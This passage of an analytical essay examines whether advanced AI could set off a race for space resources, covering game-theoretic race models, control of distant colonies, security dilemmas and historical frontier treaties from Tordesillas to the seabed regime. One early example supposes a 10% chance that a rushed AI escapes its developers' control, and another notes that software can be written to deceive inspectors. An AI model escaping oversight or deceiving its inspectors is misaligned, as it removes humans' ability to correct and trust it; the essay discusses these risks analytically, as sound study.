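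Some writers expect advanced AIs to make binding deals easily by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts it, because an AI may understand its own neural network no better than a person understands their own brain. Even ordinary code can be written to deceive experts. A programming contest in 2015 asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked legitimate but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could pretend to dismantle weapons it had kept.

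### The race to become the only power

One country might dominate because its growth accelerated first. Like Davidson, Assadi extrapolates from Britain's rise, but he suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% of world output to 95%. By his figures, Britain's share rose from about 1% to about 15%. If a country starting at 15% grew as much relative to the rest of the world, its share would reach only about 76%. To reach 95%, its output would have to grow more than 100-fold relative to the rest of the world's. Assadi also acknowledges that several countries might accelerate almost together, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

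The prospect of sole power can cause a dangerous race even if nobody would hurry afterwards. In an invented example, two rivals, A and B, have an equal chance of building an AI that would let its owner dominate the world. Each can skip six months of safety tests. If only one skips them, its chance of winning rises to 80%. But if the winner has skipped the tests, there is a 10% chance that its AI escapes control and both sides get nothing. The table gives A's expected percentage of the prize first and B's second.

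| | B skips tests | B tests |
|---|---|---|
| A skips tests | 45, 45 | 72, 20 |
| A tests | 20, 72 | 50, 50 |

Each side does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and end up worse off than if neither had. The winner can then expand into space without rushing, but by that point both sides have accepted a 10% risk of disaster. A side that expects to suffer under its rival's rule, rather than just get nothing, has even more reason to skip the tests.

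Guaranteeing the loser a share would reduce the pressure to skip the tests. In this example, neither side would gain by being the only one to skip them if the loser were guaranteed at least 43% of the prize. But nobody could force the winner to keep that promise, which is the commitment problem again. So the case that a unipolar outcome avoids a race in space is strongest if rivals create the single power together, or if one of them is so far ahead that the rest never try to compete.

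### Keeping control of distant colonies

Even a secure single power might not remain the only one. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson returns to the wave of settlement he modelled in 1998 and asks what our descendants would be like after a million years. His answer depends on how much they coordinate during a "crucial era", which starts when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible.

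While the economy or technology near Earth is still advancing quickly, rulers there can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overtake unauthorised colonists. This becomes harder as growth and invention slow. Once enough colonists with varied aims are moving away fast enough, the rulers can no longer influence the frontier with threats or rewards, and the fastest settlers gradually take it over.

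If a runaway ship flew to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light and its pursuer flew at 90%, the central power would have 3.7 years to notice and respond. If they flew at 99% and 99.9%, it would have only two weeks.

The other possibility in Hanson's account is a stable government that gives all colonists nearly the same character for a million years. Each colonist would have to stop its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self from changing. If such colonists wanted to settle space slowly, they would. The outcome therefore depends on whether the government can preserve a common character, and its power near the Sun matters only as a means to that.

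The chapter also revises the bleak picture of burnt-out systems behind the frontier. Those who stayed behind could eventually develop the whole region if departing colonists left them even a tiny fraction of the resources. Hanson assumes that they could defend an occupied system with far fewer resources than an invader would need. The first colonists' habits, which might be almost accidental, would then determine who held each region long afterwards, so a short lapse in central control could have very long-lasting effects.

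The chapter makes much the same strong assumptions as the 1998 model. Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that these assumptions will describe at least 5% of our descendants, so his model is better evidence of what could happen without coordination than of what will happen.

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, reports an estimate by Kohler of how far a government's reach can extend, based on the Roman, Mongol, Russian and British empires. Kohler puts the practical limit at about three months for a message to travel one way and six months for an army. A radio message reaches Neptune in about four hours, but one to Proxima Centauri would take 17 times the three-month limit.

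Rulers who lived for centuries might tolerate longer delays. Fast growth is the bigger problem, because the provinces of those empires did not double in size while an army was on its way. If a rebel industry doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold during a six-month voyage, which is possible even within the solar system. A central power would need enforcers in place before a rebellion began, which is the idea behind Forethought's *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe*.

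A government that foresaw these difficulties might forbid anyone to leave. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Hanson's blog, predicts a struggle between a strong world government that blocks expansion and rebels who try to escape. Even if rebels made only one attempt a year and the government stopped 99.9% of them, there would be a 63% chance of at least one escape within 1,000 years. A ban could therefore prevent a rush during the AI transition but still fail to keep humanity near the Sun.

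### When competition replaces choice

Assadi calls the outcome of uncontrolled competition an "evolutionary future", in which rivalry takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, farming spread to nearly everyone without anyone deciding that it should.

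In his account, three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition is bound to prevail without any of them, then

P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G or C)

where E is an evolutionary future, G is world government, C is coordination and D is defensive advantage. The formula assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. Someone who put each factor at 50% would have to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get the lower bound below 1%, they would need to put each factor at about 21%.

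Competition may be less decisive than the formula assumes. Assadi himself notes that countries keep many practices that seem to make them less competitive, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suspects this freedom is temporary, because it depends on people being far richer than subsistence requires and on technology changing too quickly for competition to select the best institutions for each stage. A land grab inside the solar system might also be too brief for much selection. It would favour whoever started early or grew fastest, whatever their values, and slower selection would follow in later centuries.

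His third condition is the most relevant to space. If defence is strong enough, a community can ignore its competitors without losing the power to decide its own future. Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farmers could not reach them by sea. A government that could reliably defend a small part of the Sun's light would have less reason to fear a giant neighbour.

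But the Andaman islanders already lived on their islands. Where territory is still unclaimed, easy defence makes arriving first more valuable, because latecomers cannot take the territory from whoever holds it. Easy defence reassures actors who are content with what they hold, but gives those who want more a stronger reason to hurry. It would therefore do most to prevent a race if rivals had already divided the solar system, or if most of them wanted only a little of it.

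### Would scattered powers fear and fight one another?

In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that settling space would lead to almost permanent insecurity. Torres expects settlers on different worlds to develop different bodies, minds, languages and beliefs until they could barely understand one another. Each society would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours could not tell whether it meant to attack. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

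Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that people could escape such fear by submitting to a Leviathan, a ruler with a monopoly of force. Torres replies that the distances between stars would prevent such a ruler from acting in time. Threats of retaliation might fail too, because a victim with many neighbours might not know who had attacked it. A peaceful society could then decide to strike first. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay about Torres's academic article, Torres concludes that the longer humanity delays colonisation, the better.

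The publisher's description of *Dark Skies* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, says that a species on many planets would probably form an anarchy "highly prone to total war". Law & Liberty's review of the book, *Should We Boldly Go?*, reports that he expects an "extremely offense dominant" system, in which harming others is easier than protecting oneself. He hopes to limit war through arms control and greater political unity, but Bayesian Investor's review, *Dark Skies* (2023), says he thinks large-scale space settlement would make such unity less likely.

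In a reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. He first objects that aggression and attachment to territory come from natural selection, so artificial or heavily modified minds could leave them behind. He also accuses Torres of treating very different distances alike. Messages between planets take minutes or hours, and only much longer delays would cause the isolation that Torres describes.

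Ćirković's third objection is that, in a war, defenders of a star system would have far better information and supplies than an expedition from another star. Like Sandberg, he expects that defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. The invaders could also choose from billions of undefended stars. He is especially scornful of Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy galaxies. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release, and the process would last tens of millions of years.

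The first objection is the weakest. In Fearon's and Powell's models, war can occur because the sides cannot trust each other's promises, even without anger or love of territory. Two AIs with neither motive could face the same problem. Competition among AI copies could also favour those that expand fastest, even if they have no animal ancestors.

The objection about distance is stronger, and it affects Torres's argument differently for other stars and for the solar system. Settlers around other stars might be impossible to govern, but they would also be very hard to conquer. Rivals in the solar system could reach one another within months, but they could also talk, inspect and negotiate within hours. Divergence between species may matter less than either writer suggests because, as Gottlieb points out, people could redesign their bodies and minds without leaving Earth.

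The prospect of war between stars depends largely on whether an attacker wants to seize a place or destroy it. Ćirković's argument against such wars is persuasive when the aim is seizure, but not when a frightened society wants only to remove a threat. Hanson also thinks conquest would rarely be worthwhile, but allows that an attacker might have the resources to build long-distance weapons that could destroy a settled system.

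A one-kilogram projectile at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as about 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If it came from ten light-years away, its target would have at most about five weeks between seeing the launch and being hit. A planet could not dodge it, but a small habitat could by changing course unpredictably. Societies spread over many moving habitats would therefore have much less to fear, and less reason to strike first, than societies that depended on one planet.

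Near Earth, the evidence favours Deudney. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) finds that fighting in space rewards the side that takes the initiative, although Kleitz thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent war. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, also finds that technology favours attackers, and proposes investing in defensive equipment and sharing more information. But both write about present-day military competition around Earth, and thousands of collectors spread around the Sun might be much harder to destroy than a few important satellites.

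The case for Deudney's best-known danger, the deliberate diversion of asteroids, looks weaker. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* argues that asteroids would make poor weapons because attackers would often have to change an asteroid's orbit years or decades ahead, while defenders tracked it. Nuclear weapons are smaller, easier to aim and easier to hide. The article also criticizes Deudney for never quantifying his claims or comparing the dangers he describes with those of staying on Earth. Its claim that abundant resources would make wars over resources obsolete is questionable, since an actor may want resources mainly to deny them to a rival.

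The most dangerous period may come early, while rivals can still reach one another quickly and depend on a few launch sites, factories and cities. Delay would help if they used the time to build defences or trust. But if only some of them waited, the others would take the resources, so Torres's advice to delay would need wide agreement or a strong enforcer to work.

### The price of concentrated power

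A single power could end the fear of war between equals, but Bostrom concedes that no other society would be left to offer an alternative if that power went bad. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's point that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Advanced AI might make such a state last longer. Human leaders die and their successors often change course, but an AI's operators could restore an earlier version if its goals drifted.

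Rivalry can also concentrate power. According to Gottlieb, totalitarian rule is one of the six dangers Deudney expects from space settlement, because a threatened Earth might give its government far more control. The Space Review objects that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century faced no greater outside threats than many countries that stayed free, so outside threats alone do not explain tyranny. That history is reassuring about moderate threats but may not apply to larger ones, since none of those states had a neighbour whose industry was doubling every year.

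Ćirković argues that preventing conflict by preventing diversity would itself be repressive, and that attempts to impose uniformity caused many of the worst crimes in history. A single power that only stopped unauthorised launches could leave people free to live very differently from one another, but it would still need to watch every workshop able to build a probe. As probes became cheaper, that could mean watching almost everyone.

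A rough calculation shows why the choice between one power and many is hard. Suppose that any power has a 20% chance of becoming cruel or reckless. With a single power, the chance that everything goes badly is 20%. With ten independent powers, the chance that all ten go bad is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one does is 89%. Ten powers are much safer than one if each can protect itself from the others, but much more dangerous if one bad power can conquer or destroy the rest.

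## Have treaties stopped land grabs at new frontiers before?

Treaties have helped keep states from claiming new territory in Antarctica since 1961 and on the Moon since 1967, but nobody could have made much money from owning land in either place. Where rivals expected quick wealth, they more often agreed on how to divide the land and gave its inhabitants no say. The deep seabed is a harder test for treaties, because mining there may soon be profitable and the United States is preparing to license it outside the international rules.

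### Antarctica

Seven governments claimed parts of Antarctica in the first half of the twentieth century, starting with Britain in 1908. According to Prospect's *A cold war era treaty has kept Antarctica safe*, the early claimants hoped to control tax revenue from whaling. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway followed Britain, and by 1943 the claims covered about three-quarters of the continent (Dodds 2010, *Guest editorial—the 1959 Antarctic Treaty*). The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union recognised any of the seven claims.

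Governments used markers, force and mapping to strengthen their claims. *A miracle of politics and science* (Griffiths, 2009) describes a German expedition that dropped hundreds of cast-iron swastikas onto the ice in 1939. In 1952, Argentine soldiers fired machine guns over the heads of British geologists who were trying to land. Britain deported two Argentines the following summer and sent troops to dismantle Argentine and Chilean buildings. Argentina, Chile and Britain also competed to produce the best maps and surveys of the land they all claimed.

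In 1948, the United States proposed that it and the seven countries with claims in Antarctica should run the continent together, without the Soviet Union. The claimants refused because they would have had to give up their sovereignty. Chile suggested suspending the claims instead. The idea made no progress until the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme in which twelve countries worked in Antarctica without regard to one another's claims. Dodds thinks they accepted this partly because they had committed to only 18 months.

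The same twelve countries signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in December 1959. Under Article IV, a government keeps its claim when it signs, but other governments do not have to recognise that claim. Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. This last rule removes the legal reward for rushing. A government could cite a hut it built in 1950 as evidence of ownership, but a station built in 1970 did not strengthen its owner's claim.

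The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. States with a vote can send observers to any station at any time and fly over any part of the continent. Japan, for example, inspected South Africa's station in 2010 (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*). States that joined later get a vote only if they do substantial research there, and every voting state must approve decisions.

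The Antarctic Treaty owed a good deal to luck. Griffiths points out that the negotiations took place during a brief thaw in the Cold War, which ended a few months later when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. Neither superpower was willing to leave and let the other have the continent. Britain wanted to spend less there and had considered pulling out. Argentina nearly failed to ratify the treaty because many of its politicians thought it gave away national territory. Dodds warns against drawing simple lessons from the treaty, since the outcome could easily have been different.

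No outside force compels countries to obey the treaty, and disputes go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to them agrees. But the United States and the Soviet Union both kept the right to make future claims. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Treaty Supports International Cooperation*, this made smaller countries less keen to build up their own claims. A claimant that broke the freeze could have ended up competing with a superpower.

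The Antarctic Treaty has survived a war between two of its members. Britain and Argentina fought in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area, but neither country left the treaty or moved the fighting into Antarctica. That is good evidence that the treaty can withstand hostility between members, though it has never been tested by a profitable opportunity to take land.

Mining came closest to providing one. In 1988, after six years of talks, the treaty states completed a convention that would have allowed and regulated mining in Antarctica. It could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim there joined, and Australia and France decided not to. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) banned mining instead. No company was close to mining there at a profit, so governments gave up very little by banning it.

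The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains that the mining ban does not expire in 2048, although many people believe it does. From that year, any state with a vote can call a conference to review the protocol, but a change would need ratification by all 26 states that had votes in 1991. The ban also cannot end unless binding rules on mining are in force, according to an official note to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013*.

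If a review conference adopts a change to the protocol and it has not taken effect after three years, any state can still leave on two years' notice. The OSW Centre for Eastern Studies' *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) suggests that China may turn its attention to Antarctic minerals after 2048.

Governments have struggled to agree on limits for Antarctic resources that already make money. The 1959 treaty left states' rights on the high seas unchanged, although whales were then the region's main source of income. A separate commission now regulates fishing for krill, small shrimp-like animals, and it also needs consensus. In 2026, it failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine reserve, as Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. Governments also failed to agree on new krill rules, while pressure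 to catch more was growing, according to Heilprin (2026) in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*.

The commission's existing limits have some effect. In 2025, the main krill fishery closed early as the catch approached the 620,000-tonne limit. But the commission decides by consensus, so any member that profits from fishing can block a stricter limit. Governments that want strict rules therefore do better to agree on them before anyone has much to lose.

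### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty, but it was easier to draft because nobody had yet claimed the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft in June 1966. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space, and the Americans accepted the wider scope. The Americans wanted bases on the Moon to be open to inspection at all times, as in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union preferred visits by arrangement, and the final text is closer to the Soviet position.

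Both governments signed in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing. Neither could be sure who would get there first, so each could treat the ban on claims as insurance against losing. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, stress how few countries were involved: the two superpowers and their allies did most of the drafting, when only those two could launch anything. (France had in fact launched a satellite of its own in 1965.)

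Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002) bars states from making any part of space their own by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. A state therefore cannot gain title to the Moon by building on it, just as it cannot gain title to land in Antarctica that way. But the Outer Space Treaty prohibits sovereignty outright, whereas the Antarctic Treaty only suspends the dispute over it.

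The ban on sovereignty has held so far. After Apollo 11's astronauts planted an American flag on the Moon, Congress declared by law that the flag was not a territorial claim. In 1976, eight countries on the equator claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above them. A satellite in this orbit stays over one point on Earth. Other governments ignored the claims. The eight countries could not keep anyone out, so their failure is weak evidence of what would happen if a powerful state made a claim.

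Article II mentions only national appropriation, and some American advocates of private property infer that companies may own land in space. *Star Wars* (2025), a report from the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, argues against this reading that states have traditionally guaranteed private property. A company whose government cannot grant it a piece of the Moon has no one to enforce its title. The stronger legal argument is that Article VI requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, but this would not stop a company that could defend its site without help from a court.

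The treaty does not say who owns material that someone has dug up. The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy institute, argues that extraction implies ownership and so conflicts with Article II. Past practice suggests otherwise, at least for small amounts. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the lunar rock they brought home, and a few Soviet grains sold at auction in 1993. Some countries have since passed laws that let their companies own what they mine.

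The distinction between land and what comes out of it works for a few tonnes of ice, but it would mean much less if an industry took Mercury apart, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. If mining is not appropriation, a state could remove an entire planet without claiming it. Similarly, the owner of a solar collector keeps legal ownership of it in space, and the treaty does not limit how many collectors one owner may have or how much sunlight they may block.

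The Outer Space Treaty's inspection rule also has a gap. Article XII lets other states visit stations and vehicles "on the Moon and other celestial bodies" if they give advance notice, but it does not mention equipment in open space, where most of a Dyson swarm would be.

The treaty also gives early arrivals a practical advantage. States must pay due regard to one another's activities and consult before causing harmful interference. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the countries that reach the best sites first to keep them, and later arrivals to work around those countries. The Stimson Center adds that there is no clear legal basis for settling a dispute between two countries that want the same place.

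### The Moon Agreement

In 1979, the UN General Assembly adopted a more ambitious treaty, the Moon Agreement, which covers every body in the solar system except Earth. It makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and bars any state, company or person from owning resources in the ground. When mining "is about to become feasible", the parties must set up an international regime to manage it and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that helped to explore the Moon.

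The main space powers never joined the Moon Agreement. Common Wealth counted only 17 parties in 2025, after Saudi Arabia had left, and attributes the American refusal in large part to lobbying by the L5 Society, a group of enthusiasts and entrepreneurs who wanted to colonise space. The lobbying may well have mattered in Washington, but it can hardly explain why the Soviet Union also stayed out.

The agreement's terms gave any country able to reach the Moon reasons to refuse. A country that signed would have promised to share its gains with many countries that had contributed nothing to the cost, under rules that nobody had written yet. The agreement also postponed the hardest bargaining until mining was nearly possible, when the leading countries would know they were ahead and would have less reason to share than in 1979.

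80,000 Hours suggests that countries may find it easier to agree about the very distant future, because they discount benefits that far away and can show goodwill while giving up little. But the space powers refused to sign the 1979 Moon Agreement even though lunar mining was decades off. They had accepted the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which took away only the right to make claims that none of them had made. Distance seems to make governments more willing to give up rights, but it helps less with promises to make payments of unknown size.

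### The deep seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor hold potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters belong to everyone. At the time, many people expected mining to begin within a few years, and developing countries feared that a handful of rich ones would take it all.

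The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which negotiators finished in 1982 after nine years, turned the proposal into an institution. Anyone who wants to mine needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority. An applicant from an industrial country had to survey two areas of equal estimated value. The Authority would give the applicant one to mine and reserve the other for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the applicant did not know which area it would get, it had no reason to make one better than the other.

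Industrial countries objected to much of the rest. Miners would have had to sell their technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and the Authority could limit how much metal they produced. The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it. These countries and a few others had already begun to pass their own seabed laws, and in 1984 eight of them agreed not to license mining in areas that another had already licensed.

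By the 1990s, it was clear that mining would not be profitable for some time, and developing countries had more to gain from a regime with rich members than from strict rules without them. An agreement in 1994 removed the production limits and the compulsory technology sales. It required the Enterprise to work through joint ventures on commercial terms. It also let groups of states with particular interests block decisions, and promised the United States a permanent seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany, Britain and Japan then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

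The compromise therefore brought in nearly every industrial country except the most powerful, the United States. It lasted without a serious challenge for three decades, during which nobody mined the deep seabed commercially. The Authority issued about 30 exploration contracts but never finished its rules for extraction.

That changed in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law. The law treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas and disclaims any American sovereignty over the ocean floor. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit within days. The opinion article *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) criticises the policy for letting companies bypass the UN's protections.

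American officials have since moved quickly. Another company's application to explore the Pacific seabed passed an early stage in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). In September, two conservation groups sued over the government's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, says officials failed to publish documents the law required (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

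Nobody knows yet whether the regime will survive. If the United States issues a permit and the mining loses money, other countries may keep to the convention. If it makes a profit, they will have to choose between refusing to buy the metal and licensing miners of their own.

### Dividing a frontier: Tordesillas and Berlin

Older agreements divided frontiers instead of keeping them open. After Columbus returned from the Caribbean in 1493, Spain and Portugal both claimed rights to the lands across the Atlantic. In the Treaty of Tordesillas the next year, they drew a line from pole to pole 370 leagues (roughly 2,000 kilometres) west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could take lands west of the line, and Portugal could take those to the east. Neither government consulted the tens of millions of people who already lived in the Americas.

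The treaty worked fairly well between the two signatories. When they disagreed about the Spice Islands, Spain sold its claim to Portugal in 1529 for 350,000 ducats. But nobody could measure longitude accurately enough to tell exactly where the line ran. Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far to the west of it, and in 1750 the two countries replaced the line with borders based largely on who occupied the land.

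France, England and the Netherlands had not signed the treaty, so they had no reason to respect the division. Once they could cross the Atlantic, they founded colonies wherever they could hold them. A deal between the only two powers able to reach a frontier can prevent a war between them, but it stops working as others gain that ability.

Fourteen governments, including every major European power, the United States and the Ottoman Empire, met at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 to discuss trade on the Congo and Niger rivers and rules for new claims on Africa's coasts. No African government took part. The conference's final act required a state that took new coastal territory to notify the other signatories and maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights and trade. The conference did not set Africa's borders, although people often suppose it did.

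The scramble for Africa had begun before the Berlin Conference met. France took Tunisia in 1881, Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, and Germany claimed four African territories in 1884 and early 1885. Europeans controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914. The governments at the conference had not tried to stop the scramble, and it continued afterward.

The conference probably helped restrain fighting among the larger claimants. Britain, France and Germany settled most of their African borders by negotiation and never went to war with one another over them before 1914. But Italy and the Ottoman Empire, which had both attended, fought over Libya in 1911.

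The rule about occupation probably made the scramble faster. If paper claims count for little, a government has to send soldiers and officials before its rivals do. The rule covered only coasts, and most of the coast was already taken, but governments used the same reasoning inland. In 1890, Britain forced Portugal to withdraw from land between Angola and Mozambique, partly on the grounds that Portugal did not really occupy it. It is hard to judge how much the rule sped up the scramble, because steamships, quinine and machine guns were also making conquest easier.

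A private venture also acquired a country around the time of the Berlin conference. King Leopold II of Belgium controlled the Congo through an association that he presented as humanitarian, and governments recognised the association as a state. They accepted him largely because each preferred a weak, neutral owner to a strong rival. Leopold promised free trade, then declared any land that Africans were not visibly farming to be vacant and took its rubber and ivory for himself. Forced labour, violence and disease killed enormous numbers of people before Belgium took the territory from him in 1908.

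As far as anyone knows, nobody lives elsewhere in the solar system, so a division of space would not repeat the worst of this. It could still exclude countries that cannot yet get there, as Tordesillas excluded France and England. Those countries might later reject the division if they became strong enough.

### Which conditions seem to matter

The table compares the cases on conditions that might explain their results.

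| Frontier and date of agreement | Was taking it already worthwhile? | Were all capable powers included? | Could others check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas, 1494 | Rivals expected so | Only at first | Poorly | Signatories mostly kept apart, outsiders ignored the line |
| Africa, 1885 | Increasingly | Yes | Partly | Europeans took nearly all of it within 30 years |
| Antarctica, 1959 | Not the land | Yes | Yes, at any time | No new claims by members |
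| Space, 1967 | No | Yes | On celestial bodies, by arrangement | No major power has claimed territory |
| Moon's resources, 1979 | No | No | On paper | Main space powers stayed out |
| Deep seabed, 1982 and 1994 | No | All but the United States | Through the Authority | No commercial mining yet, but American permits may be close |

Every successful treaty was agreed early, but the Moon Agreement shows that early agreement is not enough. It also matters who joins. Antarctica's twelve founders included every country able to do much there, whereas a single powerful country outside the seabed regime can now put it at risk. But a small membership causes resentment. India raised Antarctica at the United Nations in the 1950s, and Malaysia later attacked the treaty as a deal among a privileged few. The founders gradually admitted others, and 58 states attended the 2026 meeting.

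Suspending claims helped because governments could sign without having to tell voters they had lost anything. Even so, Argentina almost refused. Suspension is most useful where claims already exist, so it would matter more in space if rivals began occupying sites before reaching an agreement.

Countries gave up little by demilitarising Antarctica because its military value was low, though people did not always think it was. In the 1950s, Australian newspapers speculated about secret Soviet missile bases on the ice. The treaty's right to inspect addressed such fears, which may be why the United States wanted it so much.

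Six cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially because Antarctica had nearly all of them at once. The most informative comparison is between the Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement. Both cover the same places, and neither required anyone to give up current income, but only the Moon Agreement required the parties to share future gains. The space powers rejected it, although they had accepted the Outer Space Treaty.

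### Would these conditions survive the AI transition?

The long peace in Antarctica and on the Moon is weak evidence that treaties would hold if taking territory became profitable. Suppose someone thinks the Outer Space Treaty is equally likely to restrain states even when seizing resources is profitable or to collapse as soon as it becomes profitable. If seizing resources has never been profitable, the past sixty years would have been quiet either way, and the odds stay even. If there was a 20% chance that some state had a profitable opportunity during that time, the lack of seizures raises the probability that the treaty is strong only from 50% to about 56%.

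AI could abruptly end the period in which expanding into space is unprofitable. Low metal prices protect Antarctica because mines there would have to compete with mines elsewhere. A self-expanding industry on the Moon would not need to sell anything on Earth, so metal prices would no longer determine whether expansion was worthwhile.

Diplomacy would also have to become much faster. Negotiators took nine years to write the Law of the Sea, and an industry that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in that time. The Outer Space Treaty took only 16 months from the first full drafts to entry into force, but an industry that doubled every month would still grow about 65,000-fold over those months.

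Freezing claims would restrain less in space than it has in Antarctica, because industry in space could grow much faster. An asteroid factory that doubled in size every year would be about a thousand times as large after ten years, while an Antarctic station that nobody watched for that long would still be small. The factory's owner might gain no legal title, but if the freeze later ended, they would already hold most of what there was to divide. A freeze in space would therefore have to limit growth as well as claims.

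The Outer Space Treaty is also easier to leave than the Antarctic Treaty. A state can withdraw from it on one year's notice. A state can leave the Antarctic Treaty only if a review conference approves an amendment and that amendment fails to take effect within two years, and it must then give another two years' notice. A year's notice would at least warn rivals, but a leading state might prefer to stay in the Outer Space Treaty and describe its growing industry as the peaceful use that Article I allows.

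Some of the favourable conditions still hold. No one yet has a self-expanding industry in space, only a few states could soon build one, and none of them can be sure of being first. The superpowers were in much the same position in 1966. But control of the Moon offered them mainly prestige, whereas control of the Sun's energy could let one country dominate the others. By giving up the right to it, a government would sacrifice far more than any has in a frontier treaty.

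## Do today's space projects and laws show a race beginning?

Governments and companies are competing for a few scarce positions near Earth, but most seem to be after customers or prestige. In a race for claims, a government or company moves earlier or takes more than its own use would justify, to keep others out. In a race for prestige, it competes to be first. An ordinary investment would go ahead even without a rival. By late 2026, the clearest signs of a race for claims were in applications to operate satellites, because applying costs little and early applicants gain an advantage.

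### Owning what you dig up

In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract from an asteroid or the Moon. Congress added that the country was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though no country owns the water. If the comparison holds, these laws are compatible with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation.

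So far, the laws look like ordinary competition for investment. Luxembourg wanted to attract asteroid-mining companies, and its government lost its investment in one of them, Planetary Resources, which ran out of funds in 2018. In 2020, NASA tried to set a precedent by agreeing to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, in one case for a dollar. Two missions meant to collect soil for these sales failed in 2025.

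The American law could encourage a race later. It gives a company no right to a deposit until the company has extracted it, so nobody can reserve an asteroid by filing a claim. With ordinary machines, companies can own only what they can dig. If machines could build more machines, ownership would go to whoever's industry grew fastest.

### When a safety zone becomes a claim

The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space, in October 2020. More than 60 countries have now signed, but China and Russia have not. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. They also intend to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where other activities could cause harmful interference. A rocket landing on the Moon, for example, throws out dust and gravel fast enough to damage equipment far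 away.

Defenders argue that a safety zone is a warning and not a border. The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to consult one another, and a zone marks where they need to do so. Under the Accords, its size should suit the operation inside it, it should end when the operation ends, and other countries should keep their right of access.

Critics reply that the operator decides how large its zone is and how long its operation lasts. A base might operate for decades. The treaty forbids appropriation by use or occupation, but a country that keeps everyone else away from a site by using it gets most of the benefits of owning it.

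In 2016, the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues described how a single scientific instrument could keep others off part of the Moon without anyone claiming the land. A few high points near the Moon's poles receive sunlight almost all the time, and together they cover only about one square kilometre. Others would have to stay away from a solar telescope on one of these peaks to avoid disturbing it.

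The defenders' argument is convincing for a landing pad used for a week, but much less so for a permanent base on one of the best sites. It would fail altogether for an industry that reproduced itself. A zone that covered one square kilometre and doubled every year with the machines inside it would cover the whole Moon after about 25 years, while still meeting the condition that its size suit the operation.

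### Bases and reactors at the Moon's south pole

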